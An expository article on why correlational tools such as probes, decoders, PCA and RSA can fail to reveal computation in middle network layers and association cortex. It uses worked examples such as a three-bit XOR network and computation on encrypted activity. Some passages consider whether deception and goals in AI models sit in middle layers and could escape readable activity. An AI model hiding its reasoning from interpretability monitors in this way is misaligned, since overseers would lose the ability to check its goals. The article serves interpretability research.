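# Why correlational methods fail for middle-layer computation in neural networks and brains

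## What are middle layers and correlational methods?

Brains and artificial neural networks both turn an input into an output through a long series of intermediate steps. Researchers usually begin studying these steps by presenting many inputs, recording the activity inside the system, and working out which properties of the input or behaviour vary with it. A *correlational method* is any procedure that relates recorded activity to stimuli, labels or behaviour without changing that activity. Researchers have used these methods to explain a good deal about the parts of both systems that lie close to the input or output. They disagree about how much the methods reveal about the stages in between, which are the middle layers in a network and the association areas of the cortex in a brain.

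### From input to output in a network

An artificial neural network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and usually passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The result is the unit's *activation*, a term also used for the whole list of these numbers in a layer. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs are good. In a network that classifies images, the first layer receives the pixels and the last produces a score for each category.

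The language models behind chatbots are transformers, which are built a little differently. An input such as "The capital of France is" enters as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token has a stored list of numbers, its embedding. The *residual stream* is a running list of numbers at each token position that starts as the embedding. Every layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes two kinds of component that do this. Attention heads move information between positions, so "France" can affect the computation at "is". MLP layers are ordinary banks of units that work on one position at a time. Because layers only add to the stream, its value at any depth is the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. At the end, a fixed table of weights,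 the unembedding matrix, converts the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and "Paris" should score highest.

The *middle layers* of a network are those between the layers that mostly encode the input and the layers that mostly prepare the output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) roughly divides a language model this way. The residual stream encodes little beyond the identity of the current token at the first layer and encodes the prediction at the last, and the layers between do the computing. Neither border is sharp. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) mention an earlier attempt to find the layer of an image network where general-purpose filters give way to ones specific to the training images. The change was spread over several layers.

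### From eye to hand in a brain

When a monkey has to respond to a shape it sees, signals travel from the retina to the lateral geniculate body, a relay deep in the brain, and then to the primary visual cortex at the back of the head. *Prefrontal cortical microcircuits bind perception to executive control* describes the rest of the route in the macaque. In the second visual area, the signals split into a dorsal pathway for spatial information and a ventral pathway for information about objects. Both lead to the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. From there, signals pass through loops of deeper structures towards action, and the motor cortex sends commands towards the muscles.

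*Association cortex* comprises the parts of the cortex, chiefly prefrontal and parietal, that are neither mainly sensory nor mainly motor. Activity there depends on what the animal is doing as well as what it perceives. Bassi, Saxena and colleagues (2026) found in *Selective filtering of relevant sensory signals in parietal cortex* that when mice made decisions about sounds, their parietal responses to a sound changed with its relevance to the task.

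These stages follow a rough order. In *Mesoscale cortical dynamics reflect the interaction of sensory evidence and temporal expectation*, Orsolic, Rio and colleagues (2021) imaged the upper surface of the cortex while mice watched for a change in a visual stimulus. Small fluctuations in the evidence triggered activity that began in visual cortex, as expected from the textbook order, and spread only to a limited area, but signals related to carrying out the choice were widespread. In *Distinct roles of visual, parietal, and frontal motor cortices*, Goard, Pho and colleagues (2016) measured activity in three areas of the mouse cortex during a single task and found varied activity related to the stimulus, the delay and the response in all three.

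Even sensory and motor areas do more than process input and produce movement. Pape and Siegel (2016), in *Motor cortex activity predicts response alternation during sensorimotor decisions*, measured fluctuations over motor cortex that predicted whether a person would switch away from their previous response, seconds before the decision. *Sensory adaptation and pupil-linked arousal support flexible evidence accumulation* presents evidence from monkeys that an early visual area adapts to recent experience in ways that affect behaviour. A cortical area therefore matches a network layer only approximately. The brain also has recurrent loops, which a transformer lacks within a single pass from first layer to last.

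### The correlational methods

The simplest method is the *tuning curve*. An experimenter varies one property of the stimulus, such as the angle of a line, and plots a neuron's average firing rate against it. A narrow peak means that the neuron is strongly selective for that property. The curve's weakness is that it describes only one neuron and one variable. *Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ba, 2025) points out that neurons in both brains and networks often respond to several things at once; some dopamine neurons, for example, encode both the value of a stimulus and its salience. Neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity.

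A *probe* draws on many units together. The researcher collects activations from one layer, labels each with the property of interest (say, whether the sentence is about the past), and trains a simple classifier to predict the label. In the usual linear form the prediction is

softmax(W·h + b),

where h is the activation, W and b are numbers fitted to the labelled examples, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities. The network's own weights stay fixed throughout. Applied to brain recordings, the same tool goes by the name of *decoder*. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, note an awkward choice in its design. A linear probe may be too limited to pick up information that is present, while an unrestricted one may carry out computations of its own that no later part of the system performs.

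*Encoding models* work in the opposite direction, predicting activity from a set of stimulus properties. The researcher then reports the variance explained, which is the share of the variation in activity that those properties account for. One advantage is that this also shows how much is left unexplained. A probe can reach 95% accuracy on tense while nearly everything else in the layer goes undescribed, whereas an encoding model built on tense alone would show a large unexplained share. Neuroscientists use encoding models constantly, but interpretability researchers (who study the insides of artificial networks) seldom do, which He and colleagues regard as a missed opportunity.

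*Principal component analysis* (PCA) needs no labels. It treats each recorded pattern as a point in a space with one axis per neuron or unit. It finds the direction along which the points spread out most, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on. A few directions often account for most of the variation, so a recording from hundreds of neurons can be shown on a two-dimensional plot. The researcher then has to work out what the directions mean. According to Ba, PCA captures trends across the whole population but cannot break one neuron's activity into separate parts.

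*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) compares a system's responses to different stimuli with one another. If the stimuli are 100 pictures, the researcher computes how similar the two patterns of activity are for each of the 4,950 pairs. The resulting table shows which pictures produce similar activity. The researcher can then compare a monkey's table with a network's, even though no neuron in the monkey corresponds to any unit in the network.

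None of these methods establishes causation. A decoder may respond to something that is only correlated with the property of interest, and the system may not need the information the decoder extracts. He et al. quote the neuroscientists Kriegeskorte and Douglas: "Decoding reveals the products, not the process of brain computation."

### Interventions

An *intervention* changes the internal activity and measures what happens to the output or behaviour. The Transmitter's *Trading places*, an essay on the exchange of methods between neuroscience and machine learning, gives the example of L-DOPA, a drug for Parkinson's disease. The drug relieves symptoms but also causes headaches, so an algorithm could use the headaches to predict the relief. Treating the headaches with a painkiller would not change the relief. The correlation is enough for prediction, but only the intervention shows that the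 headaches do not cause the relief.

In animals, researchers can temporarily silence a brain area with a drug such as muscimol (inactivation), or switch genetically modified neurons on and off with light. In a network, they can change any number exactly and rerun the same input as often as they like. *Ablation* removes a unit, a direction or a component. *Activation patching* replaces an activation from one run with the corresponding activation from another. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of copying activations from "the capital of Italy is" into a run on "the capital of France is". If the output changes from "Paris" to "Rome", the copied component carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. The test can't detect information the prompts share, such as that the answer should be a city.

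Sharkey and colleagues conclude that researchers should use probes only to generate hypotheses, which they must then confirm with interventions. But The Transmitter describes cases in which one such intervention, silencing part of a network, leads researchers to attribute a function to the wrong place. In the worst case, the number of silencing experiments needed to fully explain a circuit also grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

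### Why the ends are easier to read

The classic success of correlational recording came from cells close to the input, and it depended partly on luck. In 1958 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began recording from single cells in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats. Hubel (1981), in *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978*, recalls that for about a month the cells did not respond to the spots of light they projected. They then recorded from one cell for nine hours and got nothing useful for the first three or four. When they slid a glass slide with a black dot into the projector, the cell fired rapidly. It was responding to the faint straight shadow that the edge of the glass cast on the retina, not the dot, and it responded to lines at that angle and few others.

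In *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1962) described 303 cells and classed 233 as "simple". They could use small spots of light to map where light raised a simple cell's firing rate and where it lowered it. The two kinds of region lay side by side, with straight boundaries between them. From the map they could usually predict, at least roughly, how the cell would respond to a new shape. Many of these cells responded best to a narrow slit of light, and turning the slit by more than 5 to 10 degrees usually greatly weakened or abolished the response. To explain how such responses could arise, they proposed that a simple cell receives input from geniculate cells whose preferred spots lie along a line.

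The maps that worked so well for simple cells failed for the other 70 cells, which were "complex". These made up almost a quarter of the sample, even in the first visual area of the cortex. Many hardly responded to small spots, and the experimenters found what drove one of them by trial and error with many shapes. Guessing was still feasible because a line has only a few properties to vary, such as position, angle, length and movement, but nobody has a comparable list for stages further in.

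Image networks show the same pattern at their input end. Units in the first layer commonly detect edges, and because their weights apply directly to pixels, a researcher can display the weights as a small picture and see the edge. Alain and Bengio note that these early filters are general enough to work on quite different sets of images.

At the output end the help comes from the other side. The final residual stream of a transformer is one matrix multiplication away from a score for every word, so the meaning of a direction there is simply the set of words it makes more likely. Researchers can apply the same matrix to earlier layers, a technique known as the logit lens, but Sharkey and colleagues point out that this measures only the direct effect on the output and misses whatever happens by way of the layers still to come. (The Jacobian lens of 2026 is a refinement that takes later layers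 into account.)

A unit in the middle has neither advantage, because it receives its inputs from other units and sends its output to other units. It also shares the residual stream with many of them. An MLP layer typically has four times as many units as the stream has dimensions, so Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, there are 100 times as many units before that point as the stream has dimensions, and another 100 times as many after it. All of these units communicate through the same list of numbers, so many signals must overlap (an arrangement called superposition). In 2021, Elhage and colleagues predicted from the architecture that such activations would be unusually hard to interpret, but they did not measure the difficulty.

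Earlier layer-by-layer measurements had given more encouraging results. Probes first appeared in language research around 2015, and a year later Alain and Bengio put a separate linear probe on each of many layers of image networks. In ResNet-50, a network trained to sort photographs into categories, the probe's error rate fell almost steadily, from 0.99 on the raw image to 0.77 after eight of the sixteen blocks of layers and 0.31 after the last. No layer can add information about the image that the previous layer lacked, but the category becomes easier for a linear classifier to extract with depth. A poor score in the middle therefore does not show that the information is missing. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, the probe's error fell from 8% to 2% across layers whose weights were still random, so a good score does not show that training put the information there.

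### Three claims about the middle

The view that correlational methods fail in the middle runs together three claims, which need separate evidence.

1. **The middle is hard to read.** Correlational methods recover less from middle layers and association cortex than from the stages near the input and the output.
2. **What is readable there may not be used.** A probe or decoder can be accurate on activity that has no influence on what the system does.
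3. **Plans, goals and deception are there.** The computation behind them takes place mainly in the middle layers of a network, as it is often supposed to do in the association cortex of a brain.

There is some evidence against the first of these, since He and colleagues cite work in which high-level features of meaning were easiest to decode from the middle layers of a transformer. The early evidence on location is more favourable. Gurnee and colleagues found a set of representations that a language model uses for silent reasoning. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists commenting on the result in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, place these representations in a band of intermediate layers.

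The claims are independent, so one can be true while another is false. A probe might detect the subject of a conversation in a middle layer almost perfectly, even though ablating the direction it relies on changes nothing in the output. The layer would be easy to read, but reading it wouldn't help explain what the network does. Plans might be in the middle layers and be easy to detect with a linear probe. Or the middle layers might be hard to read while plans form somewhere else, or in no particular place. To conclude that correlational methods will miss a system's goals, one has to show that the goals are in the middle layers, and also that either those layers are hard to read or the system doesn't use what can be read there.

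## Why can a correlation fail to reveal a computation?

Activity inside a system can predict the system's behaviour because it causes the behaviour, because it is an effect of the behaviour, or because the two share a cause, as with the headaches in the L-DOPA example. The pointer on a speedometer, an example from van Bree's *A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience* (2023), predicts a car's speed very accurately but plays no part in driving the car. The design of an experiment determines which of these explanations a researcher can rule out.

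### Which correlations support a causal conclusion

In *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015) worked out what a researcher can conclude about causes from brain recordings alone. They define causes by intervention. X is a cause of Y if setting X to different values from outside, written do(X = x), changes the distribution of Y.

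Correlations are easiest to interpret when the stimulus is randomised. If a coin toss decides whether a monkey sees a circle or a square, the monkey's brain cannot have influenced which shape appears, and no third factor can have influenced both the shape and the brain activity. Any difference in activity between circle and square trials is therefore an effect of the stimulus. That effect may be direct or come through other brain areas, and the monkey may or may not use it.

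Responses are harder, because an experimenter can't randomise them. Suppose that activity in a parietal area, recorded before the monkey moves, predicts whether it will reach left or right. The timing rules out the movement as a cause of the activity. But some other area could form the decision and send it both towards the muscles and to the parietal area, which would then be a bystander. The correlation looks the same either way. Recording more areas helps only if the shared cause is among them, so Weichwald and colleagues conclude that recordings alone cannot separate true causes from bystanders without further assumptions. (Experimenters can also silence the area and see whether the choices change.)

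The test so far, which encoding models use, is whether a signal taken by itself varies with the stimulus or response. A decoder with many inputs instead tests whether the signal improves the prediction when all the other signals are already available. These tests can give different results. If a stimulus drives area 1 and area 1 drives area 2, then area 2 responds to the stimulus, but adding it to a decoder that already has area 1 doesn't improve the prediction. Conversely, suppose area 1 responds to both the stimulus and the animal's drowsiness, while area 2 reflects drowsiness alone. A good decoder will give area 2 a large weight even though it is unrelated to the stimulus, because subtracting it helps remove the effect of drowsiness from area 1's signal.

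Used together, the two tests support more conclusions than either does alone:

| Varies with the condition by itself | Improves decoding given the other signals | If the condition is a randomised stimulus | If the condition is a later response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | An effect, direct or indirect | Possibly a cause, possibly a bystander |
| Yes | No | An indirect effect | Not a direct cause |
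| No | Yes | Not an effect, but helps to remove unrelated variation | Not a cause, but helps to remove unrelated variation |
| No | No | Not an effect | Not a cause |

"Direct" here means direct among the recorded signals. Weichwald and colleagues tested the rules on EEG, which records electrical activity from the scalp. They used data from 17 men who saw on-screen instructions either to rest or to plan a reaching movement, and separated the recordings into six sources. The instruction changed the strength of the 8–14 Hz rhythm in all six, but only two, in sensorimotor and visual cortex, improved the decoding when added to the other five. According to the second row of the table, the instruction therefore affected the other four only indirectly. Three of these four were in regions linked to the brain's frontoparietal attention networks. This inference treats four null results as evidence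 that those sources contributed nothing to the decoding. One of the four had a p-value of 0.126 against a cut-off of 0.10, so more data could overturn that result.

The rules also assume *faithfulness*, meaning that two variables are statistically independent only when the causal structure makes them so. This assumption excludes influences that happen to cancel exactly. Weichwald and colleagues consider such cancellation unlikely in nature.

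### What changes in an artificial network

In a feedforward network, much of this uncertainty disappears. Activations in layer 10 can influence layer 11 but not layer 9, and the researcher can record every unit, so there is no unrecorded area to worry about. (A chatbot's own words return to it as input, so this fixed direction holds only within a single pass.)

Shared causes can still produce correlations, because every unit depends on the same input. If most photographs of cows also show grass, a unit that responds to grass will predict the output "cow" even if the later layers give it no weight. An experimenter could remove this correlation by showing cows on beaches and in kitchens as often as in fields. But researchers who probe networks often use ordinary images or text, in which many properties occur together.

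Faithfulness is also doubtful in neural networks. Suppose two units always have the same value and the output is their sum. Each is a direct cause of the output, but a decoder that already has one unit's value gains no information from the other's. Neither unit would count as a direct cause under the second row of the table. Two noisy neurons would rarely match exactly, but units in a network are exact functions of the input and can duplicate one another.

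### Information that survives without being used

A second line of reasoning concerns information. The *mutual information* between a property T and an activation R is

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about T in bits and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. For a fair coin toss, H(T) is one bit. The *data processing inequality* concerns what happens when a further step turns R into f(R):

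I(T; f(R)) ≤ I(T; R).

Processing can lose information about T but can't add any, so no layer of Alain and Bengio's networks could add information about the image.

If another function can undo f, the inequality applies in both directions and the two quantities are equal. A layer that only shuffles its units therefore keeps every property of the input decodable, although it computes nothing of interest. A layer with random weights can also keep everything, as in the untrained digit network.

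Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) applied this reasoning to BERT, an early transformer, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They assumed that no two sentences produce the same activations, which implies that the activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) have since proved the corresponding property for the kind of transformer behind chatbots, in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. If the starting weights are random, different prompts produce different final activations with probability one, both before training and after any finite number of training steps. The middle-layer activations must then differ too, because the later layers compute the final activations from them. Deliberate rounding, or weights chosen to give two prompts the same activations, can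 break this guarantee, but the researchers found no such matches in billions of comparisons on six models.

Nikolaou and colleagues also recovered prompts in practice. Given the activations at every position of one layer, their algorithm tries words from the vocabulary in the first position until one reproduces the recorded activation, then repeats this for each later position. The search can be hard without that step-by-step structure. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) points out that the recovery problem has a single correct answer, but computing it efficiently is difficult.

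A middle layer therefore contains every fact that the text settles, such as the prompt's language and the number of commas in it, whether or not anyone has trained the network. Asking whether the information is there is pointless because the answer is always yes. Pimentel and colleagues accept that a perfect probe would teach us about language and nothing about the network. Their measurements also show that real probes are far from perfect. In six of eleven languages, they extracted no more information about parts of speech from BERT's activations than from simple word vectors that ignore the rest of the sentence. In principle that is impossible, since the activations determine the word. Some of the information was harder for the probes to learn from a limited number of examples.

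Layers do differ in how easily a given kind of probe can extract the information. *Conditional probing* (2021) uses a measure called V-information, which counts only the information that a chosen family of probes, such as linear ones, can use. Unlike mutual information, V-information can rise with depth. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) note in *Use and usability* that signals leaving the retina contain the identity of the object in view, but a linear decoder can extract it only after much further processing.

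Information in an accessible format may still go unused. Baker and colleagues give the example of an image network trained only to name objects. A linear decoder can extract an object's pose from the network's intermediate layers, but not from its input or output layers. The decoder would be equally accurate whether the network needs pose as a step towards naming the object or the pose is what *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls "leftover" information from earlier processing.

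### An example with three bits

A network small enough to check by hand shows several of these failures at once. Its input consists of three bits, a, b and c, each of which is 0 or 1 with equal probability and independent of the others. It has two hidden units:

h1 = 5a
h2 = b XOR c

XOR ("exclusive or") is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The output is simply h2.

A fair bit has a variance of 0.25. Multiplying it by 5 multiplies the variance by 25, so h1 has a variance of 6.25, while h2 has a variance of 0.25. When b is 0, h2 equals c, and when b is 1, h2 is the opposite of c. In both cases h2 equals 1 with probability 1/2, so it has no correlation with b. By the same argument, it has no correlation with c.

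| | h1 | h2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of total variance | 96% | 4% |
| Correlation with a | 1 | 0 |
| Correlation with b | 0 | 0 |
| Correlation with c | 0 | 0 |
| Correlation with the output | 0 | 1 |
| Output after setting the unit to 0 | Unchanged | Wrong on half the trials |

Comparing these units with the three input bits would mislead a researcher. PCA would return h1 as the main component, and a probe would decode a from the layer with perfect accuracy, even though a has no influence on the output. An encoding model that added up separate effects of a, b and c would explain 96% of the variance. The remaining 4% would look like noise, but it contains the whole computation. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that trained networks can show a milder form of the same imbalance.

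The example also violates faithfulness, because flipping b always flips h2, yet the two are statistically independent. By the last two rows of the earlier table, h2 would not count as an effect of b. The cancellation depends on c being a fair bit. If c were 1 on 60% of trials, h2 would have a correlation of −0.2 with b. Exact balance may be rare in nature, but experimenters create it on purpose because it is good practice to show every combination of stimuli equally often.

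Now suppose the trials change so that a matches the output 90% of the time, perhaps because the two properties tend to occur together in the data. The network itself stays the same. Unit h1 now predicts the output with 90% accuracy, for a correlation of 0.8. In the notation of causal inference,

P(output = 1 | h1 = 5) = 0.9
P(output = 1 | do(h1 = 5)) = 0.5.

When h1 happens to be 5, the output is usually 1, but forcing h1 to be 5 has no effect on the output. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) states the general proposition that a readout can decode a variable from a representation even when setting that variable to different values does not change the distribution of outputs.

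Better correlational work would fix the problem in this example. A linear probe trained to predict the output from both units would put its weight on h2. This works only if the researcher has kept h2 in the data, and first reducing the recording to its main component would discard nearly all of h2.

A more basic remedy is to test more variables. Unit h2 correlates perfectly with b XOR c, which was missing from the researcher's list, so part of the failure lies in the choice of hypotheses rather than in correlation itself. With three input bits the list is easy to complete, because there are only 256 possible yes-or-no functions and a computer can try them all. But with 20 input bits there are more than a million ways to choose which bits go into an XOR. Trial and error of the kind that Hubel and Wiesel used on complex cells soon becomes hopeless, and researchers mostly test the variables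 they can think of.

Even researchers looking for the right function may not recognise it, because a network can compute it in more than one way. For example, a network can compute b XOR c by adding a unit for "b but not c" to a unit for "c but not b", or by subtracting a unit for "b and c" from a unit for "b or c". The first pair of units can't distinguish 00 from 11, and the second can't distinguish 01 from 10, so neither pattern of activity can be converted into the other. RSA would show that the two networks represent the inputs differently, even though they behave identically. Lampinen and colleagues attribute part of the imbalance they measured to alternatives of this kind. They could detect these alternatives only because they knew in advance which patterns to look for, and they warn of a "streetlight effect", in which researchers study the features that give strong signals and overlook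 others that matter as much.

### Computing on encrypted activity

Lampinen and colleagues use *homomorphic encryption* to illustrate how much readable activity can differ from computation. In this branch of cryptography, a computer works on data without ever decrypting it.

A simple version follows from the XOR example. To encrypt a bit, combine it by XOR with a secret key bit, which a coin toss sets afresh on every trial. Without the key, the result is indistinguishable from a coin toss. Now give a system the encrypted bits b XOR k1 and c XOR k2. If it combines them by XOR, it gets

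(b XOR c) XOR (k1 XOR k2),

which is an encrypted form of the right answer. A final step that has access to k1 XOR k2 removes the key and produces the output. A researcher who recorded the encrypted units separately would find no correlation with b, c or b XOR c. No probe of the combined unit alone could beat chance, however powerful it was. Yet flipping that unit would flip the output every time.

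This scheme handles only XOR, but fully homomorphic encryption can carry out any algebraic computation in the same way. Decrypting the state at any step would give the corresponding state of the ordinary computation. A system can therefore compute with variables without holding them in a form that an outside observer can read.

It is a limiting case, and there is little reason to expect anything like it in a brain or a trained network. Computing this way is too slow for many practical purposes. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that practical constraints may push learning systems towards simpler formats, which would help explain why brains and networks often represent things in similar ways. A weaker form of the problem is common, though. Baker and colleagues observe that an encrypted file represents its contents only for someone who has the key and the means to use it. Whether a format is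 usable always depends on the reader. A network's later layers have weights suited to the format of its earlier layers, whereas an outside probe has to learn that format from examples.

### The argument over decoding and representation

When neuroscientists can decode information from a pattern of brain activity, they often take this as strong evidence that the pattern represents the information. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call this inference the "decoder's dictum" and argue that it is false. By a representation they mean an internal state that carries information and does its job in the system because of the information it carries.

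The usual defence of the dictum relies on the decoder being linear. A neuron roughly adds up weighted inputs, as a linear classifier does, so if the classifier can pick out a category in a single step, a downstream neuron could too. Nonlinear classifiers are too powerful for this argument. Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers are "informationally greedy" too, because they exploit any difference between the conditions, including differences the brain doesn't use.

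Their best evidence comes from fMRI, which measures blood oxygen in small blocks of brain tissue. Most cells in MT+, an area specialised for motion, encode the direction of motion, while fewer than half of those in the primary visual cortex are sensitive to it. Yet in one experiment, classifiers identified visual motion with 86% accuracy from the primary visual cortex and 65% from MT+. On the dictum, this would suggest that the primary visual cortex represents motion better. Later work found a bias in the early visual areas' responses, absent in MT+, that seems to explain the difference in accuracy. Decoding can also fail where a representation exists. In the front part of the macaque's face-processing system, single neurons strongly encode whose face the animal is looking at, but fMRI decoding could not recover the face's identity.

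These particular failures arise largely because fMRI averages over very many neurons. Researchers who study artificial networks can read every unit exactly, so they don't have that problem. The general point still applies to them, because a linear probe will read *a* from h1 as readily as a classifier exploits a bias in blood flow.

One way to test whether the brain uses decoded information is to compare the decoding with behaviour. In one study of shape discrimination, classifiers could decode a shape's category from both early visual cortex and the lateral occipital cortex, a later visual area. But decoding succeeded on the trials people got right and failed on those they got wrong only in the later area. Ritchie and colleagues accept this as useful evidence but not proof, because an area can carry information that merely correlates with what the brain uses. They prefer to test a psychological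 model of how people use the activity. For example, if people decide by comparing the activity with a boundary, they should respond faster when it lies far from the boundary, and two studies found this pattern. This test is more demanding than comparing accuracy, but by Weichwald and colleagues' rules it still relates activity to a response that nobody randomised. Activity that closely tracks the true cause without being a cause itself could therefore pass it.

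Others defend decoding for more limited purposes. In *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018), Kriegeskorte and Douglas distinguish the products of brain computation from the process, and recommend decoding as a test of whether a region contains a particular kind of information in a particular format. Baker and colleagues decline to choose a single definition of representation. Researchers use the word for a state that carries information, a state that other parts of the system could use, or a state that those parts do use, and each sense suits certain projects. On this view, Ritchie and colleagues are right about the third sense, but a linear decoder is still a good test of the second. That settles part of the dispute, but a researcher who wants to know what drives a system's behaviour still needs the third sense.

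The same argument appears in research on AI. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discusses the objection that "correlations are cheap" and treats probing's reliance on information rather than use as a general problem for the method. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) agrees with Sharkey and colleagues that researchers should follow up decoding, usually with an intervention. It cites a study of human vision in which an object's category could be decoded from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicted how people categorised the object.

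The philosopher Harding has proposed a stricter standard for language models. As *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) summarises it, activity represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the activity could in principle misrepresent the property. Harding defines use relative to a particular task, which *Representation in large language models* (2025) criticises because it makes claims about representation less general. But the restriction makes sense in the three-bit network, where h1 is idle. If someone retrained only the output to report a, h1 would become the unit the output depends on, with no change in its activity.

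## Why are neurons in association cortex hard to describe?

When monkeys learn one demanding task, about 40% of randomly sampled neurons in their prefrontal cortex become involved in it. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) point out that if each neuron had only one function, a monkey would run out of prefrontal cortex after two or three tasks. They conclude that many neurons there and in the parietal cortex have several functions and behave differently in different contexts. A tuning curve for a single variable describes such a neuron badly, and the size of the error depends on how the neuron combines its variables.

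### Pure, linear and nonlinear selectivity

Suppose a monkey sees one of two shapes, A or B, under one of two rules. Under rule 1 it should press a lever for A and wait for B, and under rule 2 it should do the opposite. An experimenter records four neurons and finds these average firing rates, in spikes per second:

| | A, rule 1 | A, rule 2 | B, rule 1 | B, rule 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure (shape) | 10 | 10 | 30 | 30 |
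| Pure (rule) | 10 | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| Linear mixed | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Nonlinear mixed | 10 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Correct response | Press | Wait | Wait | Press |

A neuron with *pure selectivity* responds to one variable. A neuron with *linear mixed selectivity* responds to several, and their effects add up. In the third row, shape B always adds 20 spikes and rule 2 always adds 10. With *nonlinear mixed selectivity*, the effect of one variable depends on the value of another. In the fourth row, rule 2 adds 30 spikes if the shape is B and none if it is A.

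The fourth neuron is easy to misdescribe. An experimenter who tested it only under rule 1 would conclude that it ignores shape. One who averaged over the rules would get 10 spikes for A and 25 for B and might call it a shape neuron, although it could equally be called a rule neuron. The problem grows with the number of variables. With five two-valued variables, six numbers fully describe a linear mixed neuron (a baseline and five effects), but a nonlinear one can need 32.

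Nonlinear mixing compensates for this by letting simple readouts compute more functions. The correct response in the table is an XOR of shape and rule, the same function as in the three-bit network. A linear readout adds up weighted firing rates and triggers a press when the total exceeds a threshold. For every pure or linear mixed neuron, the rates in the two "press" columns have the same sum as the rates in the two "wait" columns. In the third row, for example, 10 + 40 = 20 + 30. Any weighted total of such neurons has this property too. But a correct readout needs both "press" totals above the threshold and both "wait" totals below it, so the sums for the two responses can't be equal. A linear readout therefore can't produce the correct response from pure and linear mixed neurons alone, however many there are.

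The equality doesn't hold for the nonlinear neuron, because 10 + 40 is more than 10 + 10. If a readout doubles this neuron's rate and subtracts the rates of both pure neurons, it gets 0, −20, −20 and 20 in the four columns. A threshold of −10 then gives the right response every time.

### How dimensionality sets the number of readouts

The same argument can be made geometrically. With one axis per neuron, as in PCA, each column of the table is a point. For the two pure neurons, the four points are the corners of a square. Adding a linear mixed neuron can tilt or stretch the square but leaves it flat, and no straight line can separate one pair of diagonally opposite corners from the other. Adding the nonlinear neuron moves one corner out of the plane. The four points then span three dimensions, and a flat boundary can separate any group of them from the rest.

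There are 16 ways to assign "press" or "wait" to four conditions, and a linear readout of the square can produce 14 of them, all except XOR and its reverse. With more variables, the readout misses far more:

| Two-valued variables | Conditions | Possible assignments | Assignments a linear readout can produce without nonlinear mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 14 (88%) |
| 3 | 8 | 256 | 104 (41%) |
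| 4 | 16 | 65,536 | 1,882 (3%) |
| 5 | 32 | About 4.3 billion | 94,572 (0.002%) |

If the neurons mix the variables nonlinearly and in enough different ways, the points for 32 conditions span 31 dimensions, and a linear readout can produce all 4.3 billion ways of assigning one of two outputs to each condition. An animal could then learn a new task by changing only the readout's weights. Fusi made this point about flexibility to The Transmitter in *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories*.

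Nonlinear mixing can also protect against noise, as Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020) show in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*. Suppose a pure code has one neuron each for "red", "blue", "square" and "triangle", so a red square activates two neurons. A mixed code has one neuron for each combination, and a red square activates one. If the square turns blue, one neuron switches off and another switches on in both codes, so the two patterns are equally far apart. But the mixed code uses half the energy. In general, for stimuli with K features and neurons that each respond to a combination of O of them,

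(smallest distance between patterns)² / energy = 2O / K,

where the energy is the sum of the squared firing rates. At equal energy, more mixing therefore puts the patterns further apart, and noise is less likely to turn one into another. The price is a larger population. For six features with ten values each, the pure code needs 60 neurons and the fully mixed code needs a million.

The counts in the table do not account for noise. A point that lies only slightly outside the plane is separable in principle, but a readout from real neurons would often misclassify it because their responses vary. Researchers also measure dimensionality in several ways, which can give different results, and The Transmitter's *Dimensionality* (2026) warns that too much emphasis on one interpretation of it could mislead neuroscientists.

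### Prefrontal neurons in a memory task

In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) tested these ideas on recordings from 237 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex of monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw two different objects from a set of four, one after the other, and had to remember both and their order. In the recognition task, it then saw a second sequence and had to indicate whether the two sequences matched. In the recall task, it saw three objects at once and had to look at the two remembered ones in the right order. The 12 possible sequences and two tasks gave 24 conditions.

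The researchers removed the selectivity that a conventional analysis looks for by altering the data so that each neuron's average firing rate was the same in both tasks. They could still decode the task from the population, and accuracy rose as they included more neurons. The same was true for the identity of each object.

This is possible because matching the averages leaves the nonlinear mixing in place. For example, a neuron might have rates of 10, 30, 30 and 10 in the four columns of the earlier table. Its average is 20 under either rule, so the rule seems impossible to infer from this neuron alone. But if other neurons indicate that the shape is A, a rate of 30 means rule 2. A single linear readout of the rule would fail if every neuron's averages matched exactly, but a decoder that first identifies the combination of shape and rule can succeed.

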